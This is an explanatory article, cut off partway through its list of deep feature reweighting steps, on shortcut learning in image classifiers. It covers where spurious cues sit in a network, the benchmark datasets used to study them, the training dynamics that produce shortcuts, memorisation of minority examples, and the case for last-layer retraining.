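# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: where spurious cues sit inside a network and how entangled they are with core features

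## Spurious cues, core features and the layers of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Training on labelled examples adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the labels. The network can learn any pattern that improves the match, including patterns that have nothing to do with the class. When most cows in a training set stand on green pasture, pasture predicts the label "cow", and a network that relies on it misclassifies a cow at the beach.

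Benchmarks for studying shortcut learning exaggerate the correlation between the spurious cue and the label, but shortcut learning also arises in ordinary collections of photographs. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web images, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they laid a similar watermark over every ImageNet validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

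Researchers disagree about whether such patterns sit in the weights of the last layer, in early layers, in neurons that could be removed, or throughout the network, though few dispute that networks learn them. The location affects how much computation a repair needs, since refitting one layer takes far less than retraining the whole network.

### Terms

A core feature is a visual pattern that belongs to the class, such as a duck's bill, and stays predictive when the data change. A spurious cue is a visual pattern that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define the class. Singla and Feizi (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Salient ImageNet*, where one spurious cue is the fingers that tend to appear in pictures of the class "band aid". Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, add the test that changing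 a spurious cue should not change the correct label, so a frog pictured in a desert should still be labelled a frog.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) points out that water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". Similarly, flowers are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". No neuron is therefore spurious in itself, and deleting a flower detector might help the network recognize monarch butterflies but ruin its ability to recognize daisies.

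A shortcut is a decision rule in the network that relies on a spurious cue in the image and fails when the cue's correlation with the label breaks. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, including *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025). According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers rarely compare related methods because their terminologies differ. The distinction is worth keeping because a network may contain information about a cue without using it in any decision.

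Each combination of a label and a cue defines a group, so two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups. A minority group contains examples whose cue differs from the one that usually appears with their label. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) calls these examples bias-conflicting and the rest bias-aligned. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples without correcting for groups, so a group with 1% of the images has 1% of the weight in that average. Average accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

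### Waterbirds and a classifier that uses only the background

Most work on the subject uses the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, while in the test set each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

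Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, 56 of them in the smallest group. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists all four training groups, and Le and colleagues give the test counts.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
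| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On the test set it is right for 2,897 of 5,794, exactly half. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it gets every image in both minority groups wrong. Landbirds are so much more common that a classifier that predicts "landbird" for every image scores 77% on the training set and 78% on the test set, so an average accuracy in the high seventies proves little on this dataset.

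Averages also depend on the weighting. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four test groups by their share of the training set, which would give the background-only classifier 95% on the test images too. A ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 99%, 78%, 46% and 91% on the four groups, in the order of the table. Its average accuracy is 84% when the groups are weighted by their number of test images and 96% when they are weighted by the training proportions, while its worst-group accuracy is 46% in both cases.

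Networks with standard training outperform the background-only rule on minority groups, so they must use the bird to some extent. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues scored 60.0% on its worst group and 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the failure was not visible in training accuracy. Some Waterbirds labels are also incorrect, as LaBonte and colleagues note, so small differences between high-scoring methods deserve caution.

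### Five further datasets

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious cue is gender as the dataset's annotators recorded it. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men. Being male strongly predicts not being blond (98% of the men are not), but most of the women are not blond either. A rule that answered "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right on only 55% of the training images, while answering "not blond" for everyone would be right on 85%, so the background-only example has no close counterpart here. The test set has only 180 blond men, so one image shifts worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Gender may not be the only spurious cue. Wang and colleagues found neurons that focused on faces and whose most strongly activating images showed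 people of the same race.

The ISIC archive contains photographs of skin lesions, which the classifier must sort into benign and malignant. Some show coloured calibration patches beside the lesion. In the version Le and colleagues used, a patch appears in 5,526 of 11,840 benign training images and in none of the 1,571 malignant ones, so no training image contradicts the rule "patch means benign". To test whether a classifier relies on this rule, researchers insert patches into malignant test images. Le and colleagues did so for 821 images; *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) used 479 test images and 60 validation images.

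The ISIC results also show that low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than the spurious cue. The ResNet-18 of Le and colleagues recognised 37% of malignant lesions with a patch and 57% of those without one. The patch is therefore associated with about 20 points of the failure. The rest must have other causes, presumably that malignant lesions are rare in training and hard to recognise.

Two artificial datasets let the experimenter set the strength of the correlation directly. BiasedMNIST, from Bahng and colleagues, colours the background of handwritten digits. Each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour, and an image gets its digit's colour with probability ρ and one of the nine other colours otherwise. Test sets use ρ = 0.1, where the colour carries no information, so a classifier that used only the colour would score ρ in training and 10% on the test. Corrupted-CIFAR10 applies the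 same scheme to small photographs of ten kinds of object, but the cue is a type of image corruption, such as fog, frost or altered brightness. *Learning from Failure* (2020) was an early paper to use it, and *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) set the share of bias-conflicting images at 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%.

Datasets with equally strong spurious correlations can differ in difficulty. After standard training at ρ = 0.995, De Moura Matos and colleagues measured 75.1% accuracy on the unbiased BiasedMNIST test and 22.0% on Corrupted-CIFAR10. The comparison is loose because the networks differed, but digits are easier to recognise than small photographs of objects.

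The UrbanCars dataset, from Li and colleagues, has two spurious cues. Each image shows a car at the centre, a city or country scene behind it, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow to the right. The classifier must label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently. Both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 4,000 training images per class, so about ten per class have both cues against the label. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), standard training reached 98.5% accuracy when the cue combinations appeared in their training proportions and 20.0% on the worst group. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background didn't match the car, by 10.1 when only the object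 didn't, and by 61.4 when neither did. A network that loses one cue can evidently still rely on the other, and a test with a single cue would miss this.

The cues also differ in whether they occupy a distinct region of the image. One can outline a background, a patch or a cow, but not fog that covers the whole image, and gender has no clear outline either. Methods that need a mask of the cue therefore work on Waterbirds, ISIC and UrbanCars but do not work unchanged on CelebA or Corrupted-CIFAR10.

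### How an image passes through a network

Suppose a Waterbirds image of a mallard in a forest enters a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 main layers. The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the grid. Each filter is a set of weights, and at every position it computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. These sums form a map, or channel, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters typically respond to edges, colours and fine textures. At this stage the forest and the mallard occupy different positions, but the same filter may respond to the edge of a leaf and the edge of a feather.

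A normalisation layer comes next. It standardises the activations, as the outputs of a layer are called, and then rescales and shifts them with learned parameters. ResNets use batch normalisation, which computes for each channel *c*

$$y_c = \gamma_c\,\frac{x_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_c .$$

Here $x_c$ is an activation in the channel, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images; afterwards, the network uses running averages. The scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$ are learned. If $\gamma_c$ is zero, the channel outputs the constant $\beta_c$, which carries no information about the image. If $\gamma_c$ is large, the channel's pattern has more influence on later layers. The layer applies the same scale at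 every position, so it can turn down a channel that responds to foliage but not the left half of a picture. Only 9,600 of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters are these scales and shifts. After this layer, a threshold sets negative values to zero.

The image passes through eight more blocks of filters, normalisation and thresholds, which shrink the grid to 7 by 7 positions and increase the number of channels to 512. By the end, each position depends on a large part of the picture, and the outputs can represent patterns such as a bill or a canopy of trees. Each block adds its result to its input, directly or after a simple projection, so a pattern that an early layer extracts can reach much later layers with little change.

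At the end, the network averages each channel over the 49 positions. The resulting 512 numbers are the outputs of the penultimate layer, and researchers usually call each one a neuron. Averaging discards positions, so a neuron can indicate that the picture contains trees but not where they are. Everything up to this point is the feature extractor. For each class, the final linear classifier multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. It picks the class with the highest score. For two classes, this takes 1,024 weights and two constants.

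A toy example shows what this last step can do. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 for a duck's bill, another outputs 1 for water, and the classifier answers "waterbird" when bill + 3 × water − 2 is positive. A mallard on a lake scores 2 and a landbird in a forest scores −2, so the classifier gets both right. It gets a mallard in the forest and a landbird on a lake wrong, because they score −1 and 1. Changing the rule to 3 × bill − 2 classifies all four correctly without changing the feature extractor. Suppose instead that a single neuron outputs 1 for a bill and 1 for water. The mallard in the forest and the landbird on the lake then both produce a 1, and no choice of weight can separate them. Entanglement is the degree to which the same neurons, weights or directions (weighted combinations of neurons) carry both the cue and the core feature.

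ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, divides the picture into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. An extra token represents the whole image. In each of the twelve layers, every token takes in information from all the others through attention, using weights that the network computes for each image. The token for a patch of the mallard can therefore include information about distant trees from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network combines the two only as its filters' reach grows through the layers. The transformer normalises each token using that token's own statistics rather than those of the batch. Its linear classifier uses the extra token, which has no position in the picture.

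### Four meanings of "where the cue sits"

Researchers who ask where a spurious cue sits in a network may be asking any of four questions, and proponents of the main views in the dispute often answer different ones.

Someone who asks where a spurious cue sits in a network may be asking about readout, meaning which layers' outputs contain enough information to recover the cue. The usual test trains a small auxiliary classifier to predict the cue from a layer's outputs, as De Moura Matos and colleagues do at the penultimate layer. Le and colleagues measure individual neurons with a neuron spurious score, or s-score, which is the average share of a neuron's focus region in the image that overlaps the spurious cue. Much of the case for separable neurons starts from such measurements. However, readout alone does very little to locate a cue, because the raw pixels already contain the whole background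 and a good enough auxiliary classifier could recover it directly from them.

Dependence is a stronger notion. A prediction depends on the cue at a layer if changing only the cue's trace there changes the prediction. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue. At a chosen layer, they take the activations at the cue's location from the second run, insert them into the first, and measure how far the output moves towards the answer for the copy. The location is a set of grid positions in a convolutional network and a set of tokens in a transformer. A large movement shows that the prediction depends on the cue at that place, but a small one does not rule out dependence on the cue, because the cue's influence may already have spread to other positions.

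Another question is which layers training changed to produce the shortcut. Most networks in this literature start from ImageNet-trained weights, which may already respond to forests and lakes. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues kept a feature extractor fixed after ImageNet training, fitted only a new linear layer to Waterbirds, and found neurons that focused entirely on backgrounds. The background was readable in the penultimate layer even though training on Waterbirds had changed nothing there. When training does change a block of layers, the block can add to the shortcut's error by supplying the cue to later layers (spurious feature encoding) or by no longer supplying core features (core feature forgetting). The view that shortcuts are spread across the whole network is largely a claim about how much each block contributes. The claim that biased features sit in early convolutional and normalisation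 layers can be about either what is readable there or what training changed there, and the two need different evidence.

Last-layer retraining, the repair method of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), refits only the final linear classifier on group-balanced data. Its success is the main support for the view that the fault lies in the last layer. When Le and colleagues applied it to their ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82%, while the average s-score moved only from 0.45 to 0.42. The new classifier reduced the effect of the background without removing it from the feature extractor, much as the rule 3 × bill − 2 leaves the water neuron in place. Pruning, another repair, searches for a subnetwork, which is what remains of a trained network after some weights or units are set to zero. If the subnetwork does better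 on minority groups, the deleted units contributed to the shortcut, but they may also have carried core features, and the surviving units may still carry the cue.

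## How training teaches a network both the cue and the core feature

At the start of training, a network's outputs carry almost no information about the label. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss on a batch of images would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. On Waterbirds, responding to either bills or water lowers the loss, so the network starts learning both at once, at speeds that depend on how strong each signal is and how consistently it goes with the label. This process tends to fit the simplest predictive feature first, a tendency called simplicity bias. If that feature is the cue, fitting it removes much of the loss, so learning the core feature afterward lowers the loss by less.

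### Which feature grows faster at the start

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) gives a short condition for when a network learns the cue ahead of the core feature. The label $y$ and the cue $a$ are each +1 or −1, so a waterbird has $y=1$ and a water background has $a=1$. The majority share $\alpha$ is the fraction of training images with $a=y$, which is 0.95 in Waterbirds. The signal strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ measure how much a training step on one image changes the output for another image through the core feature and the spurious cue, respectively. In a linear model, each strength is the squared length of that feature in the input.

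The loss on an image is $\log(1+e^{-yh})$, where $h$ is the network's output. Before training, $h$ is zero on average, and the gradient pushes each image's output towards its label with a force of 1/2. Every image supports the core feature, whose contribution to the correct answer therefore grows at an initial rate of $\beta_c/2$. The images disagree about the cue. A share $\alpha$ of them supports the rule "water means waterbird" and a share $1-\alpha$ opposes it, which leaves a net support of $2\alpha-1$ and a growth rate of $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)/2$. The cue grows faster if

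$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c .$$

If $\beta_s=1$ and $\alpha=0.95$, the left side is 0.9, so a core feature of strength 0.8 grows more slowly than the cue, at a rate of 0.40 compared with 0.45. For a waterbird on water, the two add up and the output moves towards the right answer at 0.85. When the waterbird is on land, they oppose each other and the output moves towards the wrong answer at 0.05, so the loss on that image rises above its starting value of log 2 even though the network is learning to recognise the bird almost as fast as the background. With $\alpha=0.85$, the left side would be 0.7, and the core feature would grow faster than the cue from the first step.

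The strengths of the cue and the core feature also differ between images. In a second version of the model, Fazla and Hashemi give each image its own $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$. A minority image then gets worse at the start of training only if its cue is strong enough relative to its core feature. For example, a waterbird in front of dense forest could get worse while one on an indistinct strip of shore improves.

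The condition applies only to the start of training, and the theorem doesn't specify how long that period lasts. The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network in which separate parameters process the core feature and the cue, which rules out entanglement. Nobody has measured the two strengths for real photographs. Fazla and Hashemi do provide a check on Waterbirds, in which they showed a ResNet-50 the bird and the background of its training images separately. For landbirds on land, the output for the background alone settled much sooner than the output for the bird alone.

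Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, reached nearly the same expression for a two-layer network with a squared-error loss. In their analysis, the cue's early contribution grows with its squared length times the number of images showing the cue in the class minus the number showing it in the other class. For two classes of equal size, this gives the factor $2\alpha-1$ again.

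They also show that it matters how clean a signal is. They measure this with a noise-to-signal ratio, which is a feature's variation across images divided by its size. A uniform red background has a low ratio, and a bird photographed in many poses has a high one. Towards the end of the early phase, the core feature's contribution to the output on majority images is at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$, where $R_s$ is the cue's ratio and $R_c$ is the core feature's. If the cue's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the bound is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1.

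### How a learned cue slows the core feature

Suppose the network has learned to use the background but not yet the bird. With a 95% correlation, its best strategy is to give the class that the background indicates a probability of 95%. Each image's gradient is scaled by the probability the network gives to the wrong class, which was originally 0.5 and is now 0.05 for a majority image and 0.95 for a minority image. The average scale of the gradient toward the core feature is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 19% of what it would be without the correlation. Half of that comes from minority images, which are 5% of the data.

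*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general factor, $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which equals 0.96 when the correlation $\alpha$ is 60% and 0.04 when it is 99%. The derivation assumes that one part of the network has learned the cue perfectly while the rest still outputs almost nothing, so it describes only one moment in training.

Photographs don't let researchers vary how hard each feature is to learn, so the researchers replaced them with strings of +1s and −1s. In the main design, the core feature is the product of the values at one set of positions, and it always equals the label. The cue is the product of the values at another, smaller set, and the remaining positions are noise. A product over more positions is harder to learn, so the cue is easier to learn than the core feature. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on a continuous supply of fresh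 examples and counted the epochs until its answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature.

Easier cues and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature, and even a cue almost as hard to learn as the core feature caused some delay. As the correlation increased, training time hardly changed up to a threshold and then rose steeply. The network still learned the core feature perfectly at a correlation of 99% when data was unlimited, but slower learning lowered final accuracy when the dataset was limited, as in Waterbirds.

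Qiu and colleagues periodically refitted the last layer on balanced data to test what the hidden layer still encoded after the network had learned the core feature. When the cue was highly correlated with the label, it remained fully recoverable after long training, and the last layer's weights on it stayed large, even with regularisation. When the correlation was about 60%, the cue became harder to recover and the weights on it shrank.

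Their loss formula explains the persistence. Let $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ be the amounts that the core feature and the cue add to the output, and let $\phi$ be the function that turns an output into a probability. The average loss is

$$-\alpha\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\alpha)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

If the network has learned nothing about the core feature, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, or 2.94 at a correlation of 95%. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best value falls towards half of that, 1.47, rather than zero, because the cue still adds confidence on 95% of the images. At a correlation of 60%, the two values are 0.41 and 0.20, so the remaining weight on the cue is small. The network classifies a minority image correctly as soon as $\gamma_c$ exceeds $\gamma_s$, so it can classify every group correctly while its last layer still puts considerable weight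 on the cue.

Researchers can test whether the features a network learns first block later ones by preventing the network from using them again. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that trains a network, records the dominant directions of its weight matrices, then trains again, removing the part of each update that lies along those directions. On a difficult synthetic task, the later rounds learned the complex features that ordinary training had missed.

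### Detecting the cue in the first epochs

If the cue dominates the output early in training, majority and minority images of the same class should get different outputs before the network has learned much else. Yang and colleagues used this idea in a method called SPARE, which trains a network for one or two epochs, clusters the outputs within each class, and then trains again while drawing images from small clusters more often. The training set needs no group labels, though they used a labelled validation set to choose the epoch.

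The method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds, from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA and from 28.4% to 76.9% on UrbanCars. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 97.3% to 96.2%. The method also worked on a nine-class subset of ImageNet without a planted cue. By epoch 8, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on this subset had separated insects on green leaves from other insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. Resampling raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%.

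Qiu and colleagues found cases where early detection fails. They built a second family of features, called staircase functions, which a network learns in stages, each making the next easier. When both the cue and the core feature had this form, the network learned them concurrently, and its output never depended on the cue alone. SPARE failed to isolate the minority group, as did an older method that assumes the group consists of the images an early model misclassifies. The intersection of the inferred and true groups, divided by their union, stayed below 0.5, and resampling did not raise worst-group accuracy. The same happened with a set of composite images whose cue was nearly as hard to learn as the core feature. Benchmarks such as Waterbirds pair a hard core feature with a much easier cue, so "first the cue, then the core feature" may describe these benchmarks better than it describes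 shortcut learning in general.

### What changes with the correlation, the data and the optimiser

Le and colleagues varied the correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds by changing the share of minority images in each class. They trained a ResNet-18 four times, on training sets of equal size, and tested it on balanced groups in which the same birds appeared on both backgrounds.

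| Minority share in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

Reducing minority images from 5% of the training data to none lowered accuracy by 44 points on landbirds on water and 24 points on waterbirds on land. The growth condition can hardly account for this, since $2\alpha-1$ rises only from 0.9 to 1. The factor $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which governs the force that remains once the network has fitted the cue, falls from 0.19 to zero and so matches the drop better. A few minority images matter mainly because they keep the core feature useful after the network has learned the background.

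The last row also shows that the network learned something about birds even though its training data contained no counterexamples to the background rule. It correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. If it had used only the background, it would have answered "waterbird" equally often for both kinds of bird on the same background, and so would have been right on only about 6% of the first group and about 1% of the second.

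The source of this knowledge is less clear. Early in training, before the background has reduced the loss, the majority images do push the network to learn bird features. But the network also began with weights from ImageNet, which contains many birds, and the experiment cannot separate the two sources. A comparison with a network trained from scratch suggests that the ImageNet weights helped. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put coloured borders around CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour for each of the ten classes, and tested a small convolutional network on photographs without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when half of the training images had their class's colour, 74.8% when 80% did, 58.5% when 95% did, and 10.2% when all did, which is about what guessing would give. However, a coloured border is a far easier cue than a forest, which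 could explain part of the difference.

Which feature a network learns depends on the amount of training data as well as its composition. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the learner minimizes the length of its rule's description plus the extra information needed to specify labels the rule predicts badly. A complex core feature takes longer to describe than a simple cue, and its better predictions make up for the extra length only if there are enough examples. More data should therefore move a network from the cue to the core feature even if the correlation between cue and label stays the same. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks did switch features in the predicted order. The theory also implies that a smaller dataset can protect against an unreliable cue when the cue is more complex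 than the core feature.

Simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in every direction it changes. SGD learned features one after another, strongest first, while Muon learned them together. The training images were handwritten digits with one lit pixel whose position always matched the digit. When the researchers moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the SGD network mostly classified the image by its handwriting, while the Muon network mostly classified it by the pixel.

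The result reversed with a brighter pixel. SGD's preference for strong signals had helped when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the stronger signal. The bright pixel was stronger than the digit, so SGD favored the cue, and Muon did better on digits without the pixel. Simplicity bias therefore does harm when the cue is the stronger signal, but can protect a network when the cue is weaker.

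### Does the classification head give up the shortcut first?

The work above mostly concerns which feature a network learns, but Truong and Truong also make a claim about its layers. Weight decay, a standard training setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In their theory, a shortcut needs a few very large weights, while a solution based on core features spreads over many small ones, so weight decay slowly moves a network from the shortcut to the core features.

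They tracked the squared size of each layer's weights for 200 epochs on the bordered photographs, with a 95% correlation between border and class. This measure fell from its peak by 45% in the final linear classifier (the head) and by 31% in the first convolution. They conclude that the head stops relying on the shortcut first and that the change then spreads back to earlier layers. If so, the shortcut would be strongest in the early layers late in training.

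The inference is weak because the size of a layer's weights does not show which feature they serve. A 45% drop in squared size means that the head's weights fell to about 74% of their former size on average. If they all shrank by that factor, along with the constants, every image would keep its predicted class and the head would depend on the border exactly as before. The theory does predict faster shrinkage in layers that hold more of the shortcut, but Truong and Truong assume, without measuring it, that the head holds the most. They cannot then use the faster shrinkage as evidence for that assumption.

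Their own results show that the network had not given up the shortcut anyway. On a scale where 1.0 stands for the network trained with a perfect correlation, reliance on the border was still 0.7 at the end of training with these settings, the same as for a network trained at a correlation of 80%. Nor did shrinking weights reliably go with better use of core features:

- In the small network, the two weakest settings of weight decay left the total size of the weights almost undiminished and gave 58–69% accuracy on photographs without borders. Intermediate settings, where the weights did shrink, gave 55–58%.
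- Two versions of ResNet-18 shrank almost equally, by 66% with batch normalisation and 67% with group normalisation, yet scored 78.1% and 50.5%. These are single runs.
- On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting, so there was no move away from the shortcut whose order one could study.

On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the cue, the ratio of the head's weights to the first convolution's rose from 0.65 to 2.33 as weight decay increased. Truong and Truong count this as support for their theory, but the ratio should fall if weight decay shrinks the head faster. Their theory is also inconsistent about its central premise. They formally define shortcut solutions as having the larger weights, but later explain that networks find shortcuts first because shortcuts have the smaller weights. If shortcuts do have smaller weights, weight decay would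 favour them.

The Boolean experiments of Qiu and colleagues suggest the opposite, because the last layer's weights on the cue stayed large long after the network had learned the core feature. A direct test would be to save the network at several epochs and measure how much the prediction changes when only the representation of the border is changed at each layer. Without that test, we know from the 45% and 31% figures how the weights shrink, but not where in the network the shortcut is.

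### How networks memorise minority examples

Once a network relies on the background, the minority images have the highest loss per image. The network can reduce this loss by learning the core feature or by memorising these images, which means fitting their labels through details that no other image shares, such as a particular branch or a pattern of noise.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy problem to show that a classifier that first learns a cue can then either learn the core feature or memorise the exceptions. Each input contains a core value, a cue with five times the core value's scale, and a set of random numbers unique to that example. The cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples (the majority) and disagrees in the rest (the minority). With the random numbers set to zero, the classifier learned the cue and got nearly all majority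 examples right. It could then fit the minority only through the core value, so it shifted its weight there and generalised perfectly. With the random numbers present, it began the same way but fitted each minority example through that example's own numbers. The training loss reached zero, so no gradient remained for learning the core value.

A classifier can memorise individual examples because their long lists of random numbers are almost orthogonal to one another. Changing the weights along one example's list alters the output for that example and hardly affects the rest. Bayat and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a linear classifier trained on enough data with vanishing weight decay gets every training example right but classifies every new example by the cue. Without the example-specific numbers, the same classifier relies on the core value alone. In this model, the failure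 therefore requires both a spurious correlation and a way to memorise the exceptions.

Real networks fall between the two cases. The Waterbirds ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training image, yet it did far better on its worst test group than the 0% that pure memorisation would give. Memorisation still seems to account for a good part of the gap, because the remedy that Bayat and colleagues propose for it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. They train two auxiliary networks, each on half of the data, and have each predict the half it has not seen. They then use these predictions to keep the loss high on images that a network gets wrong unless it has trained on them.

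Two groups of researchers have looked for the neurons that memorise training images. On CelebA, *FairDropout* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy for blond men, and finds that flipping the prediction for one of them requires deleting fewer neurons than for other images. Deleting the neurons critical to individual minority images also reduced the worst group's training accuracy less than deleting those critical to images from other groups. This would be expected if each neuron critical to a minority image mattered for only one or a few images.

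In *The Silent Majority*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) zeroed up to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest gradients or weights. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and up to 2.15 in the majority groups. When they repeated the search one layer at a time, they found influential channels in several early layers, not only in the last few. They conclude that a handful of neurons memorises the minority-group examples.

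Yet this network had memorised rather little. Before the intervention, its training accuracy was 47.83% on landbirds on water and 69.64% on waterbirds on land, against more than 97% in both majority groups. Any disturbance can easily change a network's predictions on images it classifies with little confidence, so the minority groups should react more strongly whether or not the deleted channels had stored anything about them. You et al. also report the absolute size of each change, so their results don't show whether minority accuracy rose or fell. The loss of memorised details would imply a fall. To distinguish memorised details from core features, one could delete channels from a network that does fit its minority images and compare the signed change in training accuracy with the change on new images of the same group.

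## The view that the fault lies in the last layer

A network whose penultimate layer responds strongly to waterbirds' bills can still misclassify waterbirds on land if its last layer gives more weight to water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is usually what happens. They say standard training learns good core features even when the spurious correlation is strong, and the network does poorly on minority groups because its last layer weights the features badly. If so, a repair needs to change only the last layer, which in a ResNet-50 with two classes holds about 4,000 of roughly 24 million weights.

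### Evidence that standard training learns core features

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. At the usual 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey. When the training set had no minority images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5% on grey, so the others recognised birds almost as well once the background was removed.

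They also found that the score for a whole image is close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, which they take as a sign that the network processes the bird and the background nearly independently. But the scores would also add up if a single neuron summed the evidence from both, and in that case no last layer could separate the two.

A more direct test fits a new linear classifier to the penultimate layer's outputs on balanced data and measures how well it recovers the core feature. The test used images called Dominoes, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature, such as a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The networks started from random weights, so the core feature could not have come from ImageNet pretraining. When the correlation between cue and label was 95% or 99%, the new classifier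 came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the cue.

When the cue matched the label in every training image, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, but the refitted last layer still did well for some image pairs. A control experiment weakens this as evidence that the networks had learned core features. The researchers trained a network on the digits alone and refitted its last layer on the two-part images. It told coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy and cars from trucks with 61.4%, about as well as the networks trained on both halves. Features learned from digits are apparently enough to tell coats from dresses. Training on the full images clearly helped only when both halves showed digits, with 99% accuracy against 92%. The evidence that standard training learns core features is therefore strong when the training data contain some counterexamples to the cue,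 and much weaker when they contain none.

### Deep feature reweighting

The repair that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
2. Take held-out images with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each other group.
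3. Compute the penultimate layer's outputs $z_i$ for each image, and standardise each neuron to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
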